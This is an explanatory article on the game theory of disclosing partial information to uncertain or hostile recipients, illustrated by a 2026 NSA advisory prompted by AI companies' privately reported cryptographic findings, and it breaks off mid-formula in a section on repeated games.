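# Strategic disclosure of partial information to uncertain or adversarial agents

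## What a partial disclosure is and what it can change

Strategic disclosure is choosing what to tell another party, and when, in the expectation that the party will act on it. A disclosure is partial when the speaker keeps back something the listener would want to know. Economists and game theorists study these choices with tools that go back to John Harsanyi, who showed in three papers of 1967 and 1968 how to analyse games whose players do not know one another's aims or strength. The choices are harder when the listener is, or may be, hostile. Telling such a listener part of the truth can deter, reassure or redirect it, but the same disclosure can also help it reach its goal sooner.

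### A warning without the details

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that share no secret agree on one. Much of this is done with two older methods: RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, published a warning telling operators of national security systems to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that should withstand quantum computers (NSA, 2026). Its reason was that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use. The agency did not say which systems, or how an attack would work.

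Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models, reported them to the government, and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations had been going on since the summer and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

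A bank that reads the warning can replace its algorithms, but a foreign intelligence service can respond by putting more mathematicians on the problem. The service can also record more encrypted traffic now in the hope of decrypting it later, a practice the NSA said was already under way. The agency could not warn banks without also informing foreign intelligence services, so it had to decide how much to disclose.

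### The terms

The **discloser** holds information and decides what to reveal. Here that is the NSA and, a step earlier, the companies. The **recipient** receives or overhears the disclosure and then acts. The **state** is the fact in question, such as whether a practical attack on some common algorithm exists. A player's **type** is the set of facts about that player that the others do not know, such as its aims or strength. For example, the NSA does not know which readers are thieves, and the readers do not know whether the NSA had been using the weakness itself.

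A **signal**, in the technical sense, is the rule that determines how likely the discloser is to send each message in each state. "Announce every weakness" is one signal, and "announce a weakness only if somebody else is likely to find it soon" is another. Both rules can produce the same announcement, but a reader who knows the rule will learn different things from the announcement depending on which rule produced it.

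The probability that a recipient gives to a claim before the message arrives is its **prior**, and the probability it gives afterwards is its **posterior**. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim *W* and a message *m*,

$$P(W \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(m \mid W)\,P(W) + P(m \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the message arrives. The denominator is the chance that the message arrives at all.

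### Reading the list

Within hours of the warning, a cryptography engineer made exactly this kind of inference from technical guidance the NSA had published with its press release. The guidance listed algorithms for operators to look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, pointed out that the list includes the most common elliptic curves, which use 256-bit numbers, because it exempts only two larger curves. RSA is not on the list. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The agency had not confirmed his reading.

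Take some made-up numbers for a reader in his position. Before the guidance appears, the reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that someone has found a serious new attack on the 256-bit curves. If the claim is true, the reader thinks, there is an 80% chance that the NSA would write a list like this one. If it is false, the chance is 10%. The posterior is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 67\%$$

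The list also has an innocent explanation. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance did not describe the algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. An agency might well ask operators to look for unapproved algorithms in any year as routine cleanup. A second reader who takes this seriously might put the chance that the NSA would issue such a list without a new attack at 50% instead of 10%. The posterior then falls to 0.16/0.56, or about 29%. The two readers have the same prior and read the same guidance, but they reach different posteriors because they disagree about the signal, meaning the conditions under which the NSA would have issued the list.

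Real experts' interpretations varied in much the same way. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), also inferred that some elliptic curves had become too weak. He took the continued acceptance of RSA to suggest that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, or possibly that they had proved factoring to be inherently hard. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected other reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

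Had the list not appeared, the first reader's belief would have dropped to 0.04/0.76, about 5%. The reader gave the list a 24% chance of appearing, and the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is the 20% prior. So if the recipient understands the discloser's rule, a disclosure can raise or lower the recipient's belief, but the average over all possible outcomes stays at the prior. Choosing the best rule therefore means choosing how to spread the recipient's possible beliefs around that average.

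In a game, the reader's 80% and 10% come from the discloser's incentives, which depend on how readers will react. An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the equilibria that matter here, readers understand the NSA's rule correctly and respond to it as well as they can, and the NSA would not want a different rule given those responses. If readers had taken every routine list for a sign of disaster, the agency would have had a reason to write its lists differently, and the readers' numbers would no longer be accurate.

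In a **zero-sum game**, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Fewer adversarial relationships are zero-sum than the word "adversary" suggests. A foreign intelligence service that wants to read American traffic still shares the NSA's interest in keeping a working attack on common algorithms away from criminals, because banks and ministries in its own country rely on those algorithms too.

### What a message can be about

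It helps to sort the content of a disclosure before asking what it does.

Some content is about the world. It includes facts, such as the existence and location of a weakness, and know-how, such as the steps for exploiting it. In their statement, the companies disclose that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, but they give no know-how to an attacker.

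A disclosure can also concern the discloser's own strength or aims. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found flaws in deployed cryptography, they told every rival laboratory and government something about how good those models are. They also described their aims, explaining that they look for weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act.

A discloser can also say what it plans to do. The two companies said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, after earlier planning to take several more years. According to Soghoian's summary of its statement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. A discloser can still make a statement about its plans false, for example by missing a deadline,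 but it can't change the facts behind other kinds of disclosure, such as whether a curve is weak.

A single sentence often discloses more than one kind of information. NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's published research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. A reader can take that as a claim about mathematics, or as news that NIST has no plan to withdraw the standards.

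### What a message can do

The **belief effect** is the change in a recipient's behaviour caused by a change in its beliefs. For example, an operator that had planned to migrate in 2031 reads the warning and starts this winter. The warning has changed the operator's estimate of the danger but not its abilities. Belief effects can also work against the discloser. A foreign intelligence service that now expects the old algorithms to disappear within a couple of years has reason to record as much traffic as it can before then.

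The **capability effect** of a disclosure is the change in what a recipient can do, or how soon it can do it, because of what it was told. Publishing the attack would have had a large capability effect. Capability effects can also help defenders. For example, the guidance accepts larger RSA keys as a stopgap where operators cannot yet install the new methods, and an engineer protecting an old system can use that information immediately.

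A hint can have both a belief effect and a capability effect. Suppose a rival team of cryptanalysts has been dividing its time between RSA and elliptic curves, reads Valsorda's post, and moves everyone to curves. The change of plan is a belief effect. If the team then finds the attack two years earlier than it otherwise would have, that time saved is a capability effect, even though nobody taught the team any mathematics. A discloser who treats everything except the method as harmless will miss this second effect.

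The last effect comes from the act of speaking, because a recipient asks why the discloser chose to say this, to these people, now. This affects even a recipient who already knew every fact in the message. A foreign service that had found the same weakness years ago would learn no mathematics from the December warning, but it would learn that the Americans had found the weakness too, that they thought others might, and that its own advantage was running out. This effect also works through beliefs, but it deserves a separate entry because even a carefully worded message that says almost nothing still shows the recipient that the discloser chose to speak.

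Many people outside government reasoned this way in December. Edoardo Persichetti, who works on mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", so he could infer something from the fact that it was issued at all. Valsorda noticed that the agency would now accept a key exchange that combines an old method with a new one, against all its earlier recommendations, and took this as a sign of how hurried it was. The announcement also led readers to wonder whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses before the companies reported them. Soghoian raised this question and wrote that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

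### Who is listening

An adversarial recipient is one whose aims the discloser believes are opposed to its own, at least on the matter at hand. The discloser has to ask whether it could gain from sending such a recipient any truthful message. When the recipient's aims are uncertain, the discloser assigns a probability to each type the recipient might be, and the same message may do good if it reaches one type and harm if it reaches another. A rare type may matter more than a common one, as when nine readers in ten run honest systems and the tenth can break into all of them.

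The discloser and the recipient are usually uncertain about each other. Soghoian describes the NSA as both mistrusted by much of the cryptography community and the most useful source of technical information that week. Readers had to estimate the agency's type before they could decide what its guidance was worth.

Disclosures also differ in how many people get them. A **private message** goes to a chosen recipient, so the discloser can fit the content to that recipient's needs and trustworthiness, but relies on the recipient's discretion and security to keep it private. The companies' reports to the government were private. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also heard of the discovery privately. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the news had come from the American side through classified channels, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,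 separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Whitehouse then gave journalists much less information, saying that the discovery was new and valid but declining to name the algorithms.

A **public message** reaches several audiences in the same words. On December 2 the NSA and two other government offices also issued a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda thought the statement was meant for the general public, not for engineers like himself, but he observed that the phrase would fit an attack that is barely practical and that few organisations could afford to run. Wording meant to calm the public therefore gave engineers a possible clue about the cost of the attack.

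When a message is public, each reader knows that the others have read it too, which private briefings cannot fully achieve. A website gains little from installing a new method that its visitors' browsers do not support, so websites and browser makers each want to know that the other is adopting it. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call on the day it appeared, which gave their customers and suppliers some of that assurance.

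### Why the recipient should believe it

A discloser has **commitment** when it can bind itself in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. A drug company has commitment if it must fix the design of a trial beforehand and give the regulator the results, whatever they are. Without commitment, the discloser sees the facts and then says whatever suits it best, and the recipient has to allow for that.

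In **verifiable disclosure**, the recipient can check each message, so the discloser can leave facts out but cannot lie. Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, are an example. Outside cryptographers examined them and judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The papers appeared two days before the NSA's warning and concerned a separate matter. It is harder to know what a recipient should infer from the facts left out.

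**Cheap talk** is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and that nobody can check. Whitehouse's assurance that the discovery was valid comes close for a reader without a security clearance, although an official who turned out to be wrong would presumably lose some reputation. Cheap talk can still inform when the speaker and the listener want similar things, so the listener's main task is to work out how similar their aims are.

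## When informing an opponent can pay at all

A truthful message, even when believed, does not always benefit the recipient or the discloser. The easy case is a recipient whose result depends only on the facts and its own choice. Suppose the operator of a payment system believes there is a 20% chance that its encryption is weak. Replacing the encryption costs 3, and leaving a weak system in place costs 10. Without more information, the operator waits, at an expected cost of 2. If someone tells it the truth, it replaces only a weak system, and the expected cost falls to 0.6. If the messenger instead reports the opposite of the truth a quarter of the time, a report of weak encryption raises the chance of weakness to 43%, which is enough to justify replacement. The expected cost over both possible reports is then 1.55, higher than with the truth but lower than with no message.

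The unreliable messenger **garbles** the truth, which means adding noise that does not depend on the state. Write $\pi(s \mid k)$ for the probability that a signal produces message *s* in state *k*. A second signal $\pi'$ is a garbling of the first if somebody who sees only *s* could produce it by drawing a new message *s′* at random, with probabilities *Q* that depend on *s* alone:

$$\pi'(s' \mid k) = \sum_s Q(s' \mid s)\,\pi(s \mid k)$$

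David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as good as another for every lone decision-maker, whatever the payoffs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with noise added. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) give the theorem in this form in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. The garbled signal can't be worth more to a lone decision-maker, because anyone who has the original can add the noise privately. The theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, neither a report on elliptic curves nor a report on RSA is a garbling of the other, so which is worth more depends on what the operator runs.

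### How information can hurt

The guarantee no longer holds when there is a second player. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) retells an example from Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If both guess the same colour, each receives $2. Otherwise, the player who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing.

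When neither player knows the colour, player 1's guess doesn't matter. Player 2 can copy it and get $2 for certain, or name the other colour for an even chance of $6, which averages $3. Player 2 therefore names the other colour, and player 1 also averages $3.

If both players see the card, player 2 does best to name the true colour whatever player 1 has said, because this pays $2 instead of nothing if player 1 was right, and $6 instead of $2 if player 1 was wrong. Player 1 expects this and names the true colour too, since a wrong guess would pay nothing. Each receives $2, and both would prefer that neither had seen the card.

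The result also depends on who knows that a player is informed. Suppose only player 1 sees the card, and player 2 knows this. Player 2 will copy player 1's guess and both will end with $2, so player 1 loses a dollar by learning the colour. If player 1 had seen the card in secret, player 2 would still have named the opposite colour, and player 1 would have taken $6. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected on similar grounds to the claim that information can harm the player who gets it, which rests on comparing equilibria of two separate games. Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and proved that a player cannot be worse off there if only that player's information improves. On this view, player 1 is hurt because player 2 knows that player 1 knows the colour.

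A discloser can exploit this kind of harm. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, discuss two manufacturers of the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one leads and the other sees its choice before responding, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower's best response is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower has more information than before but earns less. It would like to ignore what it saw and make 4 units anyway, but once the leader has made 6, doing so would cut its profit further. The leader therefore profits from informing its rival, provided the leader cannot change its output afterwards.

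Information can also arrive too early. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at the same time which future state will occur. Suppose one grower harvests 100 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree before the season to split the harvest, each is sure of 50 tonnes. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the grower with the good year ahead has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 tonnes or nothing, and the total harvest is no larger. Economists call this loss of insurance the **Hirshleifer effect**.

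Hirshleifer's answer to the question about payment was "NONE". The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this answer and objects that it defies common sense and experience. The objection is reasonable when people can do something useful with the news. If the growers could sow a different crop after the forecast, the larger harvest might outweigh the lost insurance.

### Telling a pure opponent

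A finite zero-sum game has only one equilibrium payoff, called its **value**, so we can measure the effect of disclosure by comparing the value before and after. Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so it is often unclear which ones to compare.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give a small example that can be told as a story. A smuggler lands in a northern or a southern cove, and a patrol boat watches one of them. If both choose the northern cove, the patrol catches the smuggler, but in the southern cove it also needs a working radar, and the radar is equally likely to be working or broken. The patrol wants to maximise the chance of a catch, and the smuggler wants to minimise it.

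| Who knows the radar's state | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 |
| Patrol only | 1/2 |
| Smuggler only | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/4 |

If only the patrol knows whether the radar works, it goes south when the radar works and north when the radar is broken. Whichever cove the smuggler picks, the patrol is there with the right equipment half the time. If the patrol shares what it knows, the smuggler lands in the south whenever the radar is broken and is never caught there. When the radar works, each side has to guess where the other will go, and the patrol succeeds half the time. Telling the smuggler therefore cuts the chance of a catch from 1/2 to 1/4, which is lower than if neither side knew whether the radar worked.

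The reason is general. Let *T* be the smuggler's possible strategies without the message and *T′* its strategies with it. Every strategy in *T* is also in *T′*, because the smuggler can ignore what it hears. If *U* is the patrol's expected payoff when it plays *σ* and the smuggler plays *τ*, then

$$\max_\sigma \min_{\tau \in T'} U(\sigma,\tau) \;\le\; \max_\sigma \min_{\tau \in T} U(\sigma,\tau)$$

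The smuggler minimises the patrol's payoff over a larger set of strategies, so that payoff may fall but cannot rise. By the same reasoning, better information for the patrol can never lower its payoff. This argument does not apply to the two manufacturers because their profits do not add up to a fixed sum.

Gossner and Mertens, whose work on the problem goes back to 2001, described in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) when two arrangements of information give the same value in every zero-sum game. They had left open how to tell when one arrangement is better than another, which Peski solved using garbling in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games* (2008). Player 1 does at least as well under arrangement *u* as under arrangement *v* in every such game exactly when one can garble player 1's information in *u* and player 2's information in *v* and get the same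 arrangement. For the patrol, let *u* be "patrol only" and *v* be "both". Garbling the smuggler's information in *v* until nothing is left gives *u*, so keeping quiet is at least as good for the patrol in every zero-sum game.

It follows that truthfully telling a pure opponent facts that bear on the payoffs cannot raise the discloser's equilibrium payoff. This assumes that the players' interests are opposed over every outcome and that they start from the same prior. They must also act once, at the same time, and play equilibrium strategies, so the smuggler knows the patrol's rule for speaking. The message must change only what the smuggler knows, not what either side can do. The result concerns the discloser's payoff averaged over states. If the patrol speaks only when its radar works, a smuggler who knows that rule will take silence to mean that the radar is broken.

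Telling an opponent the truth can help if one of these assumptions is dropped. Suppose the patrol truthfully announces that its southern radar is broken, expecting the smuggler not to believe it. The smuggler takes the announcement for a bluff and lands in the north, where the patrol is waiting. The truth helped the patrol only because the smuggler misread the patrol's rule for choosing what to announce.

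Other assumptions matter less. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* proves that each player still gains from knowing more when both have private information. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, showed that once both players are almost certain of the state, whether each knows that the other knows makes almost no difference to the game's value. Websites and browser makers needed to coordinate, so a public announcement did more for them than private briefings could. Against a pure opponent that advantage nearly vanishes, so a private leak can do about as much damage as a public announcement.

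Informing such an opponent need not lower a player's payoff. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, studied two firms that divide a fixed total profit, which is larger in a good market than in a bad one. Firm 1 sets its price first, and firm 2 sees that price before setting its own. If the two markets are equally likely, firm 1's expected profit is 3.5. A market study that reveals the state to firm 1 alone is worth about 0.55 to it, but the study is worth nothing if firm 2 also sees the result. A less precise public report, after which both firms put the chance of a bad market at either 20% or 75%, is worth the same 0.55 to firm 1. Using its private knowledge would reveal some of it through firm 1's price anyway, so publishing that much doesn't reduce its profit. In repeated zero-sum games, a player's moves gradually reveal private information in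 the same way.

### A hostile recipient worth informing

Few enemies have completely opposed interests. Suppose a militia plans to raid one of a government's five depots. Both sides know that one depot holds toxic chemicals and that a raid there would poison the land on both sides, but only the government knows which depot it is. A raid on an ordinary depot gives the militia a payoff of 4 and the government a payoff of −4. A raid on the chemical depot gives the militia −10 and the government −12. If the militia stays home, both sides get 0.

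A militia that cannot tell the depots apart expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 from picking one at random, so it raids. The government expects to lose 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. If the government identifies the chemical depot, the militia raids one of the others. The militia's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 4, and the government's loss falls from 5.6 to 4. Both sides are better off, even though the militia is as hostile as before, because the information keeps it from raiding the chemical depot by mistake, which neither side wants.

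The government does not need to prove what it says. It would like to prevent every raid, but if one is coming, both sides want it to miss the chemicals. But if the government claimed that all five depots held chemicals, the militia would have reason to demand an inspection, because the government would want the militia to believe this whether or not it was true.

The advice reverses if two of the five depots hold chemicals. An uninformed militia then expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6 from an attack and stays at home. If the government names the two dangerous depots, the militia can safely attack any of the other three, and the government loses 4 instead of nothing. Before informing an enemy, a discloser therefore needs to know what the enemy would do without the information.

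The aims of the recipient matter as much. Some militias might want the disaster. Let *h* be the probability that this one does, and go back to a single chemical depot. Left uninformed, either type raids at random and costs the government 5.6. Once the government names the depot, the ordinary type costs it 4, but the destructive type goes straight to the chemicals and costs it 12. Naming the depot helps only if

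$$4(1-h) + 12h < 5.6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad h < 0.2$$

A one-in-five chance of the destructive type is enough to cancel the benefit. If the chance is lower, the government also has no reason to name the wrong depot to a militia that would believe it.

The discussion so far concerns revealing a fact about the world rather than about one's own defenses. A government that revealed how well it guards its depots would be trying to deter the raid, and would have to consider what the militia could learn about where to strike.

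### An outsider who chooses whom to tell

A discloser may also have no stake in the game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied a "maven", an outsider who holds information that matters to the players and can choose what to pass on and to whom. The **inducible set** contains every outcome that the maven can make the unique equilibrium of the resulting game. Uniqueness matters because if a message left several equilibria, the maven could not be sure which one the players would reach. The paper characterises this set for two-player zero-sum games and uses it to derive a formula for the value of the maven's information.

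The patrol and smuggler example shows how much power an informed third party can have. Suppose neither side knows the radar's state, but the engineer who services it does, and both sides can see whom the engineer talks to. The chance of a catch is 1/3 if the engineer stays silent, 1/2 if the engineer tells the patrol, and 1/4 if the engineer tells the smuggler. If a catch is worth $1,200 to the patrol, these chances are worth $400, $600 and $300. The patrol would therefore pay up to $200 for a private tip if the engineer would otherwise stay silent, and up to $300 if the engineer would otherwise tell the smuggler.

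An outsider can even charge for withholding information. In the card game, each player would pay up to a dollar to stop someone from showing the card to both of them.

### When disclosure pays

*Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan and colleagues, proves that more information always helps every player if, with the fuller information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other the game allows. Games between adversaries almost never meet that condition. The raid does not meet it, since the government would prefer no raid at all, yet naming the depot helped both sides. Even in a game where information does not always help, a discloser can gain if the particular message leads its recipient to do something better for the discloser than it otherwise would.

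For a recipient of uncertain type, write $P(t)$ for the probability of type *t*. Let $D_t^{\text{told}}$ and $D_t^{\text{untold}}$ be the discloser's expected payoffs when that type has and has not received the message. Disclosure pays if

$$\sum_t P(t)\,\bigl(D_t^{\text{told}} - D_t^{\text{untold}}\bigr) > 0$$

If the discloser will act the same way whether or not it speaks, a recipient type that does not change its action adds nothing to the discloser's expected gain, and any type that does change expects to do better by it. The discloser can therefore gain only from changes that both sides prefer, as when the militia avoids the chemicals, or from a recipient's mistake. A discloser that also changes its own conduct can gain at the recipient's expense, as the manufacturer that produced first did by choosing a larger output, knowing that its rival would see it.

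The net effect of a public message is the sum of these gains and losses over everyone who hears it. The NSA, for example, could expect to benefit from its December warning only if faster migration by banks would help it more than the extra recording by foreign intelligence services would hurt it.

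## How much to reveal, by message or by action

The government in the depot example could either name the depot or keep quiet. A discloser with commitment has many more options, because it can set a rule in advance for how often to send each message in each state. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how to find the best such rule, and economists now use its model as the starting point for questions about how much to reveal.

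### The prosecutor and the judge

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the result whatever it is, and the judge knows how he set up the investigation.

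Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation convicts twice as many. It comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, so after a "guilty" result the chance of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 50\%$$

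A 50% chance of guilt is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent. Her beliefs are accurate, since she expects half the people she convicts to be guilty, and half are. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everyone.

A guilty defendant never tests "innocent", because the prosecutor would lose a possible conviction. The "guilty" result only barely convinces the judge, because if it left the judge any more certain, the prosecutor could win more convictions by letting a few more innocent defendants test "guilty". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both patterns hold widely. A recipient who takes the action the discloser likes least is certain that it is the right one, and a recipient left in doubt is usually indifferent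 between two actions.

To find the best signal in general, let $\mu$ be the recipient's belief and $\hat v(\mu)$ the discloser's expected payoff once the recipient holds that belief and acts on it. For the prosecutor, $\hat v$ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors to average out at the prior $\mu_0$, and it requires nothing else: for any collection of posteriors with that average, some signal produces it. The discloser's problem is therefore to choose a distribution $\tau$ of posteriors that solves

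$$\max_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\hat v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

On a graph of $\hat v$, splitting the prior into two posteriors means drawing a straight line between two points of the graph and reading off its height above the prior. The best possible height is that of the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that lies nowhere below the graph. This curve is the **concavification** of $\hat v$, written *V*. The prosecutor's graph is a single step, and its concavification climbs in a straight line to the top of the step and then stays flat:

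$$V(\mu) = \begin{cases} 2\mu & \text{if } \mu \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } \mu > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad V(0.3) = 0.6$$

The gain from choosing a signal is the gap between *V* and $\hat v$ at the prior. If $\hat v$ is concave, there is no gap, so silence is best. If $\hat v$ is convex, full disclosure is best.

A sender who disagrees with the receiver may do best by revealing everything or by revealing nothing. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a politician sets a policy at the level she expects to be best for society, and a lobbyist prefers a weighted average of society's best level and some extreme target. The lobbyist should pay for a study that reveals everything if the best level has more than half the weight, and for no study at all if it has less than half. The choice depends on how strongly the lobbyist's preferred level changes with the facts, not on how extreme the target is.

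All this depends on the discloser being committed to reporting what the tests find, because a prosecutor whose tests cleared the defendant would want to report something else. Some disclosers are bound by law, by a reputation they need, or by having to register a trial before running it. For the rest, the model still gives an upper bound, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can leave the discloser better off. Without commitment, the outcome depends heavily on how the recipient interprets silence.

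### When a convincing message also teaches

The judge can use the prosecutor's report only to reach a verdict, but a military rival might do more with what it learns. Suppose a navy is testing a sensor that may be able to find submarines. A rival gives the sensor a 30% chance of working and will keep its submarines in port if its estimate reaches 50%. Having them stay in port is worth 1 to the navy. But a rival that reaches 50% will also start building its own sensor. That project will succeed if the navy's sensor works, in which case the navy loses *L*, and will fail otherwise.

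The navy can commit to publishing trials that are as noisy as the prosecutor's investigation, to publishing fully accurate trials, or to publishing nothing.

| Rule | Chance of deterring the rival | Expected capability cost | Navy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.3*L* | 0.3 − 0.3*L* |
| Partial disclosure | 0.6 | 0.3*L* | 0.6 − 0.3*L* |

Partial disclosure beats full disclosure for any value of *L*. The extra positive results come from a sensor that doesn't work, so they deter the rival without giving it any information. Partial disclosure beats silence only if *L* is below 2. Publishing positive results less often shrinks the payoff in proportion, because fewer true positives also allow fewer false ones, so it isn't a useful compromise.

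When *L* lies between 1 and 2, the rule benefits the navy on average, but the navy loses each time the sensor really works, because it gains 1 from deterrence and loses more than that from the lesson. A navy that knew its sensor worked would want to hide the result, so its commitment has to hold against temptation whether or not the sensor works.

*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) studies a different cost, that of producing the information. The discloser's cost is proportional to how much the signal is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and highest when all possibilities seem equally likely. With a moderate cost, the prosecutor gets convictions in 43% of cases instead of 60%. An "innocent" result now leaves a 15% chance of guilt, because definite proof of innocence would cost too much. With a cost five times as high,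 he doesn't investigate at all.

As the cost of producing information rises, the best signal gradually becomes less informative. The navy's capability cost, by contrast, doesn't change the best signal until *L* reaches 2, at which point the navy should stop publishing.

Both costs fit the concavification method because they depend only on the beliefs that the signal produces. Many real capability costs also depend on what the signal contains. For example, two reports can leave a rival equally sure that a sensor works, though only one includes the circuit diagram. In such cases the discloser has to compare the reports themselves, because a graph of beliefs doesn't show the difference between them.

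### Announcing the strength of the guard

Hernández and Neeman (2018), in *How Bayesian Persuasion can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, apply the model to deterrence. In their simplest example, a city has no parking inspectors on two days out of three and a full team on the third. Drivers can't tell which day is which, and park illegally unless they expect at least 40% of a full team. If the city says nothing, they expect 33%, so they park illegally every day. If the city announces the truth each morning, they park illegally only on the two-thirds of days without inspectors.

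The best rule is to announce "high" on every day with inspectors and on three-quarters of the days without, and "low" on the rest. After "high", the chance that the team is out is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3}} = 40\%$$

Drivers then obey, and illegal parking happens only on "low" days, one day in six. The "low" message amounts to a public amnesty. By admitting on some days that nobody is checking, the city makes its warning credible on the others. Hernández and Neeman note a widespread belief in Tel Aviv that the city doesn't enforce parking rules from Friday evening to Saturday evening.

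The amnesty would do more harm if the offenders were more dangerous. Suppose burglars who know that no patrol is out do *c* times the usual damage. Average daily damage is then 1 if the city stays silent and *c*/6 if it makes the announcements, so it should make them only if *c* is below 6. If the full team came out on half of all days, burglars with the same threshold as the drivers would stay at home without any message, and the city should say nothing.

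How well a city deters illegal parking depends on where it sends inspectors as well as what it says about them. Hernández and Neeman give an example with three neighbourhoods that need 2, 3 and 4 units of enforcement to deter illegal parking, and a city that is equally likely to have 1, 10 or 14 units. With an allocation poorly matched to these needs, the city can deter drivers everywhere five-sixths of the time. If it always divides its units in the proportions 2:3:4, it can send the message that deters drivers more often on days when it has only one unit, which raises the share to eleven-twelfths.

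A city short of inspectors will be tempted to announce "high" every morning. Hernández and Neeman argue that journalists would notice, and that a patient city would rather keep its credibility. They also concede that real drivers probably reason less exactly than those in the model. Deterring a driver at exactly 40% leaves no margin for such imprecision.

### Secrets that show in a player's moves

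Drivers learn about enforcement from the city's announcements, but a military rival can also learn from the other side's actions, because every move based on a secret reveals some of it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the 1995 book that made their work public, Sorin describes how hard it had been to obtain the original reports from 1966 to 1968.

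In the basic model, chance picks one of two zero-sum games, which the players then play repeatedly. Player 1 knows which game it is, but player 2 knows only the probability *p* that it is the first. Both players see each other's moves but not the payoffs during play. Let *u*(*p*) be the value to player 1 of a single round in which neither player knows which game it is.

Player 1 can always secure *u*(*p*) per round by ignoring the secret. It can also let its first move depend on the secret, which splits player 2's belief into two posteriors, and ignore the secret from then on. With the right split it secures the concavification of *u*, which Aumann and Maschler wrote cav *u*. They proved that it can't do better in the long run. If $v_n(p)$ is the value per round of a game with *n* rounds, then

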